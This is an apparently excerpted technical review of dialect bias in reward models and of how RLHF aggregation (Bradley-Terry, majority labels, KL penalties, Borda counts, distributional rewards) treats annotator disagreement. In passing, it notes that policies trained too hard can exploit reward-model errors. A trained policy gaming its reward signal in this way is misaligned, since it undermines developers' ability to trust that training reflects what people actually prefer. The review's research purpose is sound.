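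Mire and colleagues tested reward models directly for dialect bias. They took 1,843 non-programming prompts from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for these models. Each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, nearly all in something close to SAE. A program translated the prompts and answers into AAE using ten grammar rules, such as dropping *is*, and ten rules that respell words to suggest pronunciation. In earlier work, AAE speakers had judged each grammar rule accurate at least 91.4% of the time and rated the respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

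In the first experiment, a reward model was correct if it scored the better answer above the worse one. All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE version, by 1 to 7 percentage points and about 4 on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12. In one case, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal above the answer "1234" when the whole exchange was in SAE, but scored "1234" above the refusal when it was in AAE.

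Some of this loss may come from bad translation. The program turned a statement that 45 divided by 9 is 5 into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", and one reward model then scored the wrong answer, 22.5, higher. The program also turned advice to "manage" negative feelings into advice to "manned" them. AAE speakers can leave out *is*, but few would write either sentence. Mire and colleagues acknowledge that the translation rules make mistakes. They did not test similarly garbled SAE texts, which would have helped separate the effect of dialect from that of garbling.

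The second experiment compared scores for the AAE and SAE versions of the same text. Mire and colleagues report the difference in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), where a positive *d* means that the SAE version scored higher. On the machine-translated answers, *d* was positive for all 17 models and ranged from 0.44 to 1.03, a moderate to large difference.

The pattern changed when people had written both versions. Most of these 2,365 pairs matched a tweet by an AAE speaker with an SAE version that someone else had written. Eleven of the 17 models scored AAE higher, nine of them significantly, and the other six scored SAE significantly higher. The values ranged from −0.65 to 0.34 and averaged about −0.07.

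Mire and colleagues call these results mixed and rely mainly on the machine-translated set because it resembles real preference data. The tweets in the human-written set answer no prompt, so the reward models had to score them with an empty one. That is a fair reason for caution, but the machine-translated set has a more serious flaw for judging how reward models treat AAE as people write it.

Translation may also explain part of the reversal. The original is in SAE in the machine-translated set but usually in AAE in the human-written set. The original scored higher for every model in one set and for most models in the other, so the scores may partly reflect what a text loses in translation. The type of model may matter too. The three models that favoured human-written AAE most strongly were all trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), and their scores are calculated differently from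 those of a separate reward model.

The third experiment tested whether reward models favour answers in the user's own dialect. They favoured the SAE answer after an SAE prompt, but all 17 also favoured it after an AAE prompt, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. For 13 of them, this preference was slightly weaker than after an SAE prompt. A policy trained on such scores would learn to answer AAE speakers in SAE. This experiment used only machine-translated text, so it has the same problem with garbled answers.

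Evidence from real tweets supports this, although it concerns language models rather than reward models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models the beginning of a tweet by an AAE speaker and two possible endings. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Across all 17,479 tweets, all six models favoured SAE endings even after AAE beginnings, and the effect was strongest with grammatical constructions such as *ain't nobody*. But another language model had written the SAE versions, so the models' choices may partly reflect a preference for smooth machine-written prose over hurried tweets.

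### One answer to a question in two dialects

A newer study avoids garbled answers by leaving the answer alone. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models on 1,200 reasoning problems that AAE speakers had rewritten in their own dialect. Each correct answer appeared once after the SAE question and once after the AAE question. Yang calculated the difference in reward as

Δ*r* = *r*(SAE question, answer) − *r*(AAE question, answer)

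If a reward model's scores depended only on the content, Δ*r* would be zero. It differed significantly from zero for eight of the ten models. Five scored answers higher after the SAE question and three after the AAE question.

The direction also depended on the kind of problem. Pooled over all ten models, answers to programming problems scored higher after SAE questions, while answers to logic and planning problems scored higher after AAE questions. The difference for mathematics was not significant. All these effects were small, at most 0.25 standard deviations.

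Yang writes that every reward model switches its preference by topic. Readers cannot check this from the published tables, which average across models when reporting results by task and across tasks when reporting results by model. The pooled averages also give more weight to reward models with a wider range of scores. It is safer to say that the models disagree with one another and that the average changes with the task.

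Yang also had the reward models score single-word answers to a prompt asking what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Each answer was a word or fragment found only in the AAE texts, such as *lil*, or only in the SAE texts, such as *Calculate*. Nine of the ten models gave the AAE words higher average scores. Yang concludes that reward models do not simply penalise dialect words, and that any penalty depends on context.

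That conclusion seems right, but the word test is weak evidence about dialect. Words that appear only in the SAE versions of reasoning problems and tweets may be poor candidates for the greatest thing ever. *Calculate*, for example, is a strange answer whatever one thinks of SAE. A fairer test would compare words with the same meaning, such as *going to* and *finna*, in the same sentence.

### What the experiments support together

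The results look less contradictory once one separates where the AAE appears and who wrote it.

| Comparison | Source of the AAE | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse answer, all text in one dialect (Mire and colleagues) | Translation rules | All 17 models less accurate on AAE, 12 significantly |
| AAE or SAE version of an answer (Mire and colleagues) | Translation rules | SAE higher for all 17 |
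| AAE or SAE version of a text, no prompt (Mire and colleagues) | People | AAE higher for 11, SAE for 6 |
| AAE or SAE answer to an AAE prompt (Mire and colleagues) | Translation rules | SAE higher for all 17 |
| Same answer after an AAE or SAE question (Yang) | People | Higher after SAE for 5, after AAE for 3, no clear difference for 2 |
| Single words (Yang) | People and translation rules | AAE higher for 9 of 10 |

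Reward models react to dialect even when the meaning stays the same. SAE had the advantage for every model when the AAE came only from translation rules, but the direction varied when people wrote the AAE. The two papers therefore do not establish that reward models generally penalise AAE as its speakers write it, nor do they rule this out for any particular model. Nobody has yet run the most informative test, in which AAE speakers write both prompts and answers and also say which answers they prefer. Mire and colleagues call for human-written data of this kind.

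Until then, a developer cannot assume that one reward model behaves like another. Even whether a reward model is built on the base or instruction-tuned version of a language model can matter. Two of Yang's reward models, both from the Allen Institute for AI, are built on versions of the same Llama model. The one built on the base version scored answers 0.41 points higher after SAE questions than after AAE questions, while the one built on the instruction-tuned version scored them 0.19 points higher after AAE questions.

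The experiments are also poor evidence about whether prestige is a cause, because neither paper traces a score back to an annotator. Reward models usually start as pretrained language models, which assign AAE lower probability before annotators have compared any answers. In Yang's tests of nine such models, a fragment of an AAE question typically received a little over half the probability of a fragment of the SAE version.

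Differences in reward need not follow social rank. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) gave reward models the same content in several languages and found that English received the lowest average score. Language models acting as judges rated Hindi and Hebrew highest and gave lower ratings to French, Italian and Spanish. If overt prestige alone explained the scores, English would probably not have come last. Scores for dialects of one language may follow a different pattern, but the result is a reason not to read every gap as a judgment of the speakers.

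Language models do reproduce familiar stereotypes when asked about them directly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three language models rated each tweet in 2,019 pairs for traits such as intelligence, politeness and articulateness. They rated the AAE versions as less articulate and less coherent than the SAE versions. The same pairs make up most of the human-written set in Mire and colleagues' study, and most of the reward models had given the AAE versions in that set higher scores. The dialect preference a system appears to have therefore depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

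The gap between the dialects generally grew when the language models saw both versions side by side. For DeepSeek-V3 it grew by about half on average, although some versions of Llama did not show a consistent increase. Preference data come from this kind of comparison, and some developers use language models as the judges. If human annotators react similarly, collecting preferences this way would exaggerate dialect bias, but Kondapally and colleagues did not test people.

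They also found that naming the dialect widened the side-by-side gap for two of the three models. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, by contrast, information about dialect made human annotators more lenient. An instruction that helped human annotators therefore may not work on a model that replaces them.

### The dispute over "delve"

In the best-known public argument about annotators' English, critics claimed that preference training had spread a variety of English rather than suppressed one. ChatGPT uses the word *delve* unusually often. In April 2024 Alex Hern wrote in *The Guardian* that *delve* is much more frequent in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and argued that African workers who helped train ChatGPT had passed the word on to the model, so that it now "writes slightly like an African". Rohit Aggarwal, a professor at the University of Utah,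 made a similar claim on LinkedIn and referred to the annotators' "linguistic quirks".

Ugwuanyi checked the claim against the NOW corpus, a large collection of online news from many countries. From 2018 to 2022, *delve into* appeared between 1.47 and 1.69 times per million words. Its frequency rose to 4.68 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was 4.38 in 2024. The phrase was most frequent in several Asian Englishes, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not among the top countries.

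These figures show that *delve* is not especially Nigerian, and that commentators who traced it to Africa overlooked places where it is more common. They do not refute what Hern wrote, because Nigerians could use *delve* more than Americans do and less than Malaysians do. Hern compared Nigeria with England and the United States, and Ugwuanyi gives no separate rates for those three countries. News writing also differs from business correspondence.

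Even if Hern is right about Nigerian usage, the explanation also requires that enough Nigerians worked on the relevant data and that their choices or sample answers favoured the word. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) lists human feedback as one of several possible causes, along with the training algorithm and the settings used to generate text, and warns that separating their effects is not straightforward. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier work pointed to human feedback but that conclusive evidence is missing.

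Ugwuanyi's own account of annotation gives another reason for doubt. It cites interviews with annotators in India, Kenya, Nigeria and elsewhere who felt that strict quality checks based on Western norms removed their English from the data. If those checks work well, less Nigerian usage should reach the model. Ugwuanyi still thinks that some of it must get through, which is plausible but gives no reason to think that *delve* in particular did.

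The reaction to *delve* is better documented than its origin. Paul Graham, an American investor, wrote that an unsolicited email containing the word must have come from ChatGPT, and his post drew more than 17 million views. Nigerians and others replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before ChatGPT existed. One called the post "dangerous and colonial" and recalled that teachers had flogged pupils for speaking their local languages. Several said that professors already suspect foreign students of cheating and would now have another excuse.

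Ugwuanyi argues that commentators singled out *delve* for ideological reasons. In one list of the words ChatGPT uses most, *explore* came first and *delve* only ninth, yet nobody treats *explore* as proof of fraud. This comparison supports the argument but doesn't settle it, because readers notice a word when it is more frequent than they expect, and *explore* was already common.

Ugwuanyi also criticises Hern for calling it "the final indignity" that African English now sounds like a machine, which Ugwuanyi takes to mean that sounding African is undesirable. A kinder reading is that the indignity is suffered by workers who helped build the system, because readers now mistake their English for its output. Aggarwal's "quirks" is harder to defend because the word implies that American usage is normal.

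The dispute over *delve* concerned a standard English word, which the Nigerians who use it learned as part of the formal English their schools rewarded. AAE speakers risk a lower score because their grammar departs from the standard, but Nigerian writers came under suspicion even though they followed one. Readers elsewhere did not expect that vocabulary from a person. An annotator who shared Graham's reaction would reject an answer containing *delve*, and the preference record would not show whether the objection was to the word, to machine prose or to the people who write that way.

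## What a single reward score does with disagreement

Suppose 100 French speakers compare two answers that differ only in the spelling of one word. Sixty prefer *août* and 40 prefer *aout*. A reward model gives each answer a single score and does not store the vote count. The influence of the 40 therefore depends on how the developer turns votes into scores and how hard the developer trains the language model to raise its score.

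### From votes to scores

The usual link between votes and scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons that also underlies chess ratings. If answer A has score *r*(A) and answer B has score *r*(B), the gap between them is *d* = *r*(A) − *r*(B), and

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

The function σ is called the logistic function. A gap of 0 between the two scores means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer A, and a gap of 3 means that 95% do. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the split, because only the gap matters.

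Training looks for the gap that makes the recorded choices most probable. If a share *p* of annotators chose A, the average log-probability of their choices is

*p* log σ(*d*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − σ(*d*))

The slope of this expression with respect to *d* is *p* − σ(*d*). The expression therefore peaks where σ(*d*) = *p*, which gives

*d* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

For the French speakers *p* is 0.6, so the gap is log 1.5, or 0.405. If 90 of them had preferred *août*, the gap would be 2.20.

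The share of annotators who chose each spelling can still be calculated from the gap between the scores. But the Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has one true quality, which annotators perceive with random error. On this reading, the 40 who chose *aout* misjudged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes this as a smaller gap absorbing the disagreement. Like the preference data behind it, the gap does not distinguish people who mildly prefer one spelling from people who reject the other.

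### What majority voting discards

Many reward models never receive the 60%. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that prominent projects reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label. If the whole community voted on every pair, every label would favour *août* and *p* would be 1. The formula would then have no finite answer. A wider gap always fits the labels better, so its final size depends on when the developer stops training or on a separate penalty for large scores.

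The distortion is smaller when a few speakers vote on each pair. Suppose a developer collects many pairs that differ only in this spelling, has a new random sample of speakers vote on each, and keeps the majority label. The reward model then learns the following gap.

| Votes per pair | Labels that favour *août* | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 64.8% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 68.3% | 0.77 |
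| 15 | 78.7% | 1.31 |

Paying for more votes makes each label more likely to match what most people prefer, but it also makes the reward model overstate the size of that majority. A developer can avoid this by recording every vote separately, which keeps the reward gap at 0.405 however many people vote.

### How training amplifies a small majority

The developer next trains the policy to earn high scores. If that were the only aim, the policy would always give the answer the majority prefers, even if that majority were only 51%, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. The answer with *août* would score slightly higher, so the policy would always write it.

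In practice developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly because a policy that chases the score too hard can exploit the reward model's mistakes. The policy then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and β is the weight of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(*r*/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For two answers, dividing one probability by the other gives

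odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^(*d*/β)

Since *d* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the last factor equals (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β). If the starting model writes both spellings equally often, a 60% majority has these effects:

| β | Odds of *août* after training | Share of answers with *août* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
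| 0.1 | 57.7 to 1 | 98% |

The policy reproduces the annotators' split only at β = 1. Direct preference optimisation is designed to reach the same optimum, so the exponent applies there too. Labelling each pair by majority vote amplifies the majority's preference further. With three votes per pair and β at 0.1, the share of *août* rises to 99.8%. Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case in which the minority's preference practically disappears.

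Starting models rarely write two forms equally often, and under the formula this imbalance affects what the trained model writes. Suppose a Belarusian model writes Taraškievica in one answer out of a thousand, and 60% of annotators prefer it. With β at 1, training raises its share to 0.15%. With β at 0.1, the share reaches 5.5%, so the model still writes the official norm about 19 times out of 20, even though most annotators prefer Taraškievica. If filtering has reduced the starting probability to zero, no reward score can raise it.

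Lopsided starting odds seem to be common. Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that one answer often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that differences in length are the cause, because each additional word lowers an answer's probability. Two answers that differ only in one spelling should therefore have closer probabilities.

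The 98% figure assumes that the reward model has learned the exact share and that training reaches its optimum. Developers often stop training earlier. Reward scores also tend to be on the wrong scale, for instance because the reward model has overfitted its training data, and dividing them by β may partly correct this. A β of 0.1 therefore does not prove that an assistant has exaggerated a majority, but it is a good reason to check by counting what the assistant writes.

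Xiao and colleagues regard the amplification as a bias. Their example is a restaurant chain that asks a model whether customers want a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish, and needs to know whether the split is 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. They propose a different penalty that makes the policy's proportions match the reward model's. A modified form of the penalty, which kept the text natural, reduced the mismatch by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B.

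Matching is less attractive for spelling, because readers would get *août* or *aout* at random. A single house spelling is a reasonable aim, but here nobody has chosen it. Developers choose β to keep the text fluent and the reward model hard to exploit, but that choice also determines how often 40% of French speakers see their own spelling.

### Three spellings and the Borda count

With two options the score at least ranks the majority's choice first. With three it may not. In a new invented case, a word has spellings A, B and C, and speakers rank them as follows:

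| Share of speakers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | B | C |
| 40% | B | C | A |

A wins a majority vote against either B or C by 60 to 40, but everybody prefers B to C. Adding up each spelling's win rates gives A 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, and C 0.4 + 0 = 0.4. These totals, called *Borda counts*, equal the average points per voter when a first place earns two points and a second place one.

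If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put B 0.31 above A, and C 1.24 below A. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of speakers prefer B to A, when only 40% do. It cannot match all three results because three scores have only two independent gaps. B must score far above C to fit the unanimous vote for B over C. Scoring A above B would put A even further above C, which would fit very poorly because 40% of speakers prefer C to A. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy would write B about 95% of the time.

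In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator had in mind. They proved that Bradley-Terry training averages over hidden context so that one answer scores higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

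Halpern and colleagues prove that the answer with the higher average observed win rate must have the higher score. At the best fit, the slope of the training objective with respect to each answer's score is zero, so the answer's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. The result follows because raising an answer's score always raises its predicted win rate.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models compute all their scores with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, as a result, some of these models can score an answer below another that every annotator likes less.

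In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) show the reversal in a trained language model. They asked the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to name a favourite colour. Their 2,048 artificial comparisons came from a population with the same two rankings, in which 60% preferred blue to red to green and 40% preferred red to green to blue. Standard training made the model answer "red" almost every time. When they removed green, which was nobody's first choice, from the options, the model answered "blue" almost every time.

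When rankings of three options form a cycle, with each option losing to another by two to one, all three Borda counts are equal. The standard policy still chose only one colour, presumably because random variation in training gave that colour a slightly higher score and optimisation amplified the difference.

B may still be defensible, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring compromise answers to which no group strongly objects, and a community might reasonably want its assistant to use such a spelling. Borda is usually criticised for rewarding blandness, which is hardly a fault in a spelling but could be one in a dialect, where the compromise would often be the standard variety.

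More seriously, rankings leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about grants for poor students. Their votes lead the assistant to drop information that a minority badly needs. The same problem can arise when choosing a script. Suppose 80% of annotators slightly prefer Latin letters and gain one point from them, while 20% cannot read them and lose ten points. The Latin script leaves annotators 1.2 points worse off on average, but it wins the vote four to one and gets the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has.

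### How the choice of drafts affects the winner

In the three-spelling case, the developer could change the winner without changing anybody's opinion. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the fitted scores depend on which comparisons the dataset contains. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and C in a share *q* of its drafts. Counting a draft's comparison with its own spelling as a tie, the average win rate of A minus that of B is

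0.1 − 0.5*q*

A ranks above B when C appears in fewer than 20% of the drafts, and B ranks above A when C appears more often than that. The drafts come from the starting model, so the amount of C in the pretraining text can decide whether the annotators' votes favour A or B, even though no annotator likes C best.

Rare spellings with many variants make this easier. Tashlhiyt writers, for example, spelled one short phrase in at least four ways. If C stood for many improvised spellings, each variant would add an easy win for B and a narrower win for A. Halpern and colleagues discuss the general problem of near-duplicates, which language models produce in large numbers, and describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many similar alternatives.

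The correction needs a measure of how close two answers are. If that measure is similarity of meaning, the method will give the answers with *août* and *aout* almost the same score. This suits a developer who wants the reward to ignore spelling, but doesn't help one who wants annotators to choose the spelling.

Borda counts also reward insincere voting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the 60% who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, the totals would become 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A would win. To do this, annotators would need to coordinate and know roughly how the scoring works. Most have no reason to bother, but committed supporters of a spelling reform might have one.

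### What annotators disagreed about in two datasets

The examples so far assume a known split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied how often annotators split in practice, why they did, and how reward models handled those splits. They obtained the individual votes behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and could call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of both answers on a scale of 1 to 5 for each of about 12,000 pairs, and Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between the two scores as a preference.

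The researchers called a pair of answers diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, excluding pairs where every annotator had only a slight preference or saw a tie. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. They developed a list of causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs per dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more from each, with more than one cause allowed per pair.

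| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the assistant is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

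The list of causes does not include dialect, spelling or script, but annotators may still disagree about them. If nearly all the answers were in one variety, as Mire and colleagues found in other preference data, annotators had almost no such differences to disagree about. A cause behind one dispute in 500 would also more likely than not be absent from 300 pairs. Finally, the researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers, so they would probably classify an annotator who disliked an unfamiliar idiom in the longer of two answers as someone who prefers short ones.

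Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 pairs held back from training. The score gaps for divided pairs were similar to those for pairs on which annotators agreed. One of the HelpSteer2 models, which predicts the 1-to-5 scores directly from combined labels, gave an average gap of 1.57 on agreed pairs, 1.22 on divided pairs and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. The gap was larger, at 1.34, on the pairs where annotators were most sharply divided than on divided pairs overall.

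Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a large public reward model, was similarly decisive. It gave the response it scored higher an 84% chance of being preferred when annotators agreed, and a 76% chance when most of them saw a tie. Language models used as judges did no better on MultiPref, where they picked a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided annotators and 73% of the pairs annotators agreed on.

Developers could not have relied on a small gap here as a warning that people disagreed. When a sharply divided pair was compared with one that was not, the divided pair had the smaller gap 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority label did not help.

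The Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of zero when people split evenly on a pair whose votes were in the reward model's training data. But Zhang and colleagues tested new pairs, for which a reward model has to predict disagreement from the text. Disagreement over a contested spelling may be easier to predict than disagreement over whether an answer is too long, since the same two spellings recur in thousands of answers. A reward model trained on individual votes might then learn the 60% fairly accurately, but nobody appears to have tested this. Adding a predicted variance to each score is one way to make disagreement visible.

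### When one score is enough

A single score is simple to train and use. Optimisation needs a number to raise, so a developer who keeps every annotator's opinion must still combine them before the policy can produce text. A score also ranks all answers consistently, even when a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. For a spelling that few people care about, these advantages probably outweigh a slightly inaccurate count of opinions.

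Standard training may respect majorities more often than the three-spelling case suggests. Some of the researchers who described preference collapse defended standard training a year later. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that under mild assumptions it ranks answers as majority votes would. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the condition as one evaluator per comparison. But the recorded majority is then just that evaluator's vote, and in the three-spelling case a randomly chosen speaker would prefer B to A 40% of the time.

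The best argument for one score is that much disagreement is noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, the fitted scores rank the options by their average value, as they should. Careless clicking fits this description because it affects all spellings alike, but loyalty to a spelling affects some spellings more than others. In the three-spelling case, some people rank A first and the rest rank it last, while nobody ranks B below second.

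Amplifying a majority preference can be right when the disagreement is noise. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer *août*, nobody prefers *aout*, and the other 70% have no preference and pick at random. Annotators then choose *août* 65% of the time. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained policy writes *août* 99.8% of the time, which suits everyone who has a preference. But if the other 35% of choices came from people who value *aout*, the same training would nearly eliminate their spelling. The reward model receives identical data in both cases, and no single β suits both.

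People sometimes answer questions on which they have no view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research in which respondents gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. It then examines two human feedback datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment of harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

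These results support the claim that noise is common, but they give less reason to expect averaging to remove it. Purely random answers would mostly have cancelled out, but these answers leaned in one direction. The inconsistent annotators may also have held different opinions from the others. If so, excluding them removed views as well as noise. The ratings were also about harm, and people may be more or less consistent when judging harm than when judging spelling.

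A few votes are not enough to distinguish real disagreement from error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels with three annotators per post, acknowledges that a two-to-one split might mean a real difference of judgment or one person who misread the post.

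## Reward models that keep disagreement

Suppose again that 60 of 100 French speakers prefer an answer with *août* and 40 prefer the same answer with *aout*. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep the 40 speakers' preference from being lost in a single score. Some change only the labels that a reward model learns from, while others train several reward models at once. Each method retains different information about the 100 speakers.

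### Soft labels and margins

A *soft label* is the share of annotators who chose an answer. Here it is 0.6, whereas majority voting would have recorded 1. Using soft labels has the same effect as recording every vote separately. The best-fitting gap between the two French answers is again 0.405, and the label doesn't distinguish mild preferences from strong ones.

Soft labels still have advantages over majority labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* trained reward models with both kinds of label on four datasets. Majority labels produced wider gaps between scores and tended to make the predicted probabilities less accurate, even where the reward model picked the better answer more often. In another test, a small language model trained on majority-label rewards soon began to score worse on a stronger reward model, because it had learned to exploit errors in the majority-label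 rewards.

Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives in Play*, found a similar benefit in text classifiers. With soft labels, the distance between one classifier's predictions on irony and the annotators' split fell from 0.655 to 0.134, where 0 is a perfect match. The classifier's average confidence also fell, from 98% to 89%, which is reasonable when people disagree. If 60% of speakers prefer one French spelling, a classifier predicting a speaker's preference should be 60% confident in that spelling.

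Soft labels require several votes per pair, and in 2024 few public preference datasets supplied them. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, therefore had Llama-3 70B make ten synthetic judgments of each pair, and turned them into a margin:

*m* = |votes for A − *n*/2| / (*n*/2)

A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, and a 6–4 vote gives 0.2. The reward model then minimises

−log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected) − *m*)

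so it needs a wider gap on unanimous pairs than on divided ones to achieve the same loss. The chosen answer is still the one that the original human annotator picked. Because a vote of 4–6 also gives a margin of 0.2, the margin contains no information about which spelling is more popular. Nor does it hold the gap down. If 60% of the original labels favour *août*, a margin of 0.2 raises the best-fitting gap slightly, from 0.405 to 0.45.

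Padmakumar and colleagues tested the method on 150 pairs of answers, comparing the reward model's predictions with three annotators' estimates of how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. On prompts with several good answers, the margin raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.63, but it made no real difference on prompts with one correct answer. Two answers that differ only in a spelling would count as paraphrases, and the test included just 26 pairs of paraphrases. The synthetic votes are a bigger problem for contested norms, because Llama's ratings of the two spellings may differ from those of French speakers. Zhang and colleagues released the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so later studies could train on real vote shares.

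### A mean and a variance for each answer

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of values. In one version it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The input is still a set of pairwise choices, and training makes those choices as probable as possible under

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

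where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60% preference for *août* requires the fraction in brackets to equal 0.253. The means could be 0.36 apart with standard deviations of 1, or 3.6 apart with standard deviations of 10, and the votes fit both equally well.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves a general version of this problem by showing that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes no prediction. That alone would be harmless, because the most divisive answers would still have the largest standard deviations. But if each answer appears in only one comparison, the model has to estimate two means and two standard deviations from a single vote share. In the paper's experiments, the means and standard deviations remained strongly correlated, and this kind of reward model performed about as well as an ordinary one.

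Zhang and colleagues got more information out of MultiPref by also using its ties and labels for slight and significant preferences. They modelled the difference in value between two answers as a normal distribution. Differences of less than 0.5 in either direction count as ties, those from 0.5 to 1.5 as slight preferences, and larger ones as significant. They trained the reward model to match how often annotators gave each label.

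Strength labels can distinguish a community with mild preferences from one split into two hostile camps. Suppose 60% of values favour *août* in both communities. About 15% of annotators should report a significant preference if the difference in value between spellings has a standard deviation of 1, and about 77% should if the standard deviation is 5. An assistant's choice of spelling matters much more in the second community.

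Zhang and colleagues' training method worked better than the original by Siththaranjan and colleagues, though not very well. Given one pair of answers that sharply divided annotators and one that did not, their reward model identified the divisive pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and ordinary reward models did slightly worse than that. The original method scored 55% and 57%, but it was much worse at predicting which answer annotators preferred.

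Ratings from two spelling camps may have two peaks, which a normal distribution cannot represent. Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 to predict how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5. This model can represent an answer that some people rate 5 and others rate 1, and it identified divided pairs 65% of the time. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) learns distributions with more flexible shapes. These had several peaks more often when human ratings were more divided.

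*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* adds two yes-or-no labels to each answer, recording whether its value exceeds a low and a high threshold. Suppose the low threshold, "acceptable", is 0 and the high one, "good", is 1. In each of two communities, half the speakers call an answer with *août* good, but 90% of speakers in the first and only 60% in the second find it at least acceptable. The mean is 1 in both, but the standard deviation is about 0.8 in the first and 3.9 in the second. The two labels therefore determine both the mean and the standard deviation.

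However, the experiments took these labels from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, not from people. On one benchmark, the labels raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on MultiPref from 73% to 82%. Some of that gain may come from copying a stronger system, since none of the baselines received the extra labels. The mathematics would work equally well with speakers' judgments, but a developer would have to collect them.

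Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest using the distribution to avoid risk, by training the policy on a low percentile of an answer's value instead of the mean. Suppose each French speaker assigns 1 to their preferred spelling of the word for August and −1 to the other. At the 30th percentile both spellings are worth −1, because more than 30% of speakers dislike each. An answer that avoids naming August and is worth 0 to everyone would score higher. Such an answer works only where the disputed word isn't needed.

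Careless answers can also cause a large variance. Ghafouri and colleagues propose dividing the variance of a rating into two parts, one from people who answer inconsistently and one from people who consistently disagree with each other. A developer can estimate the first part only by asking some annotators the same question again, perhaps in different words or a different order.

### Separate predictions for each annotator

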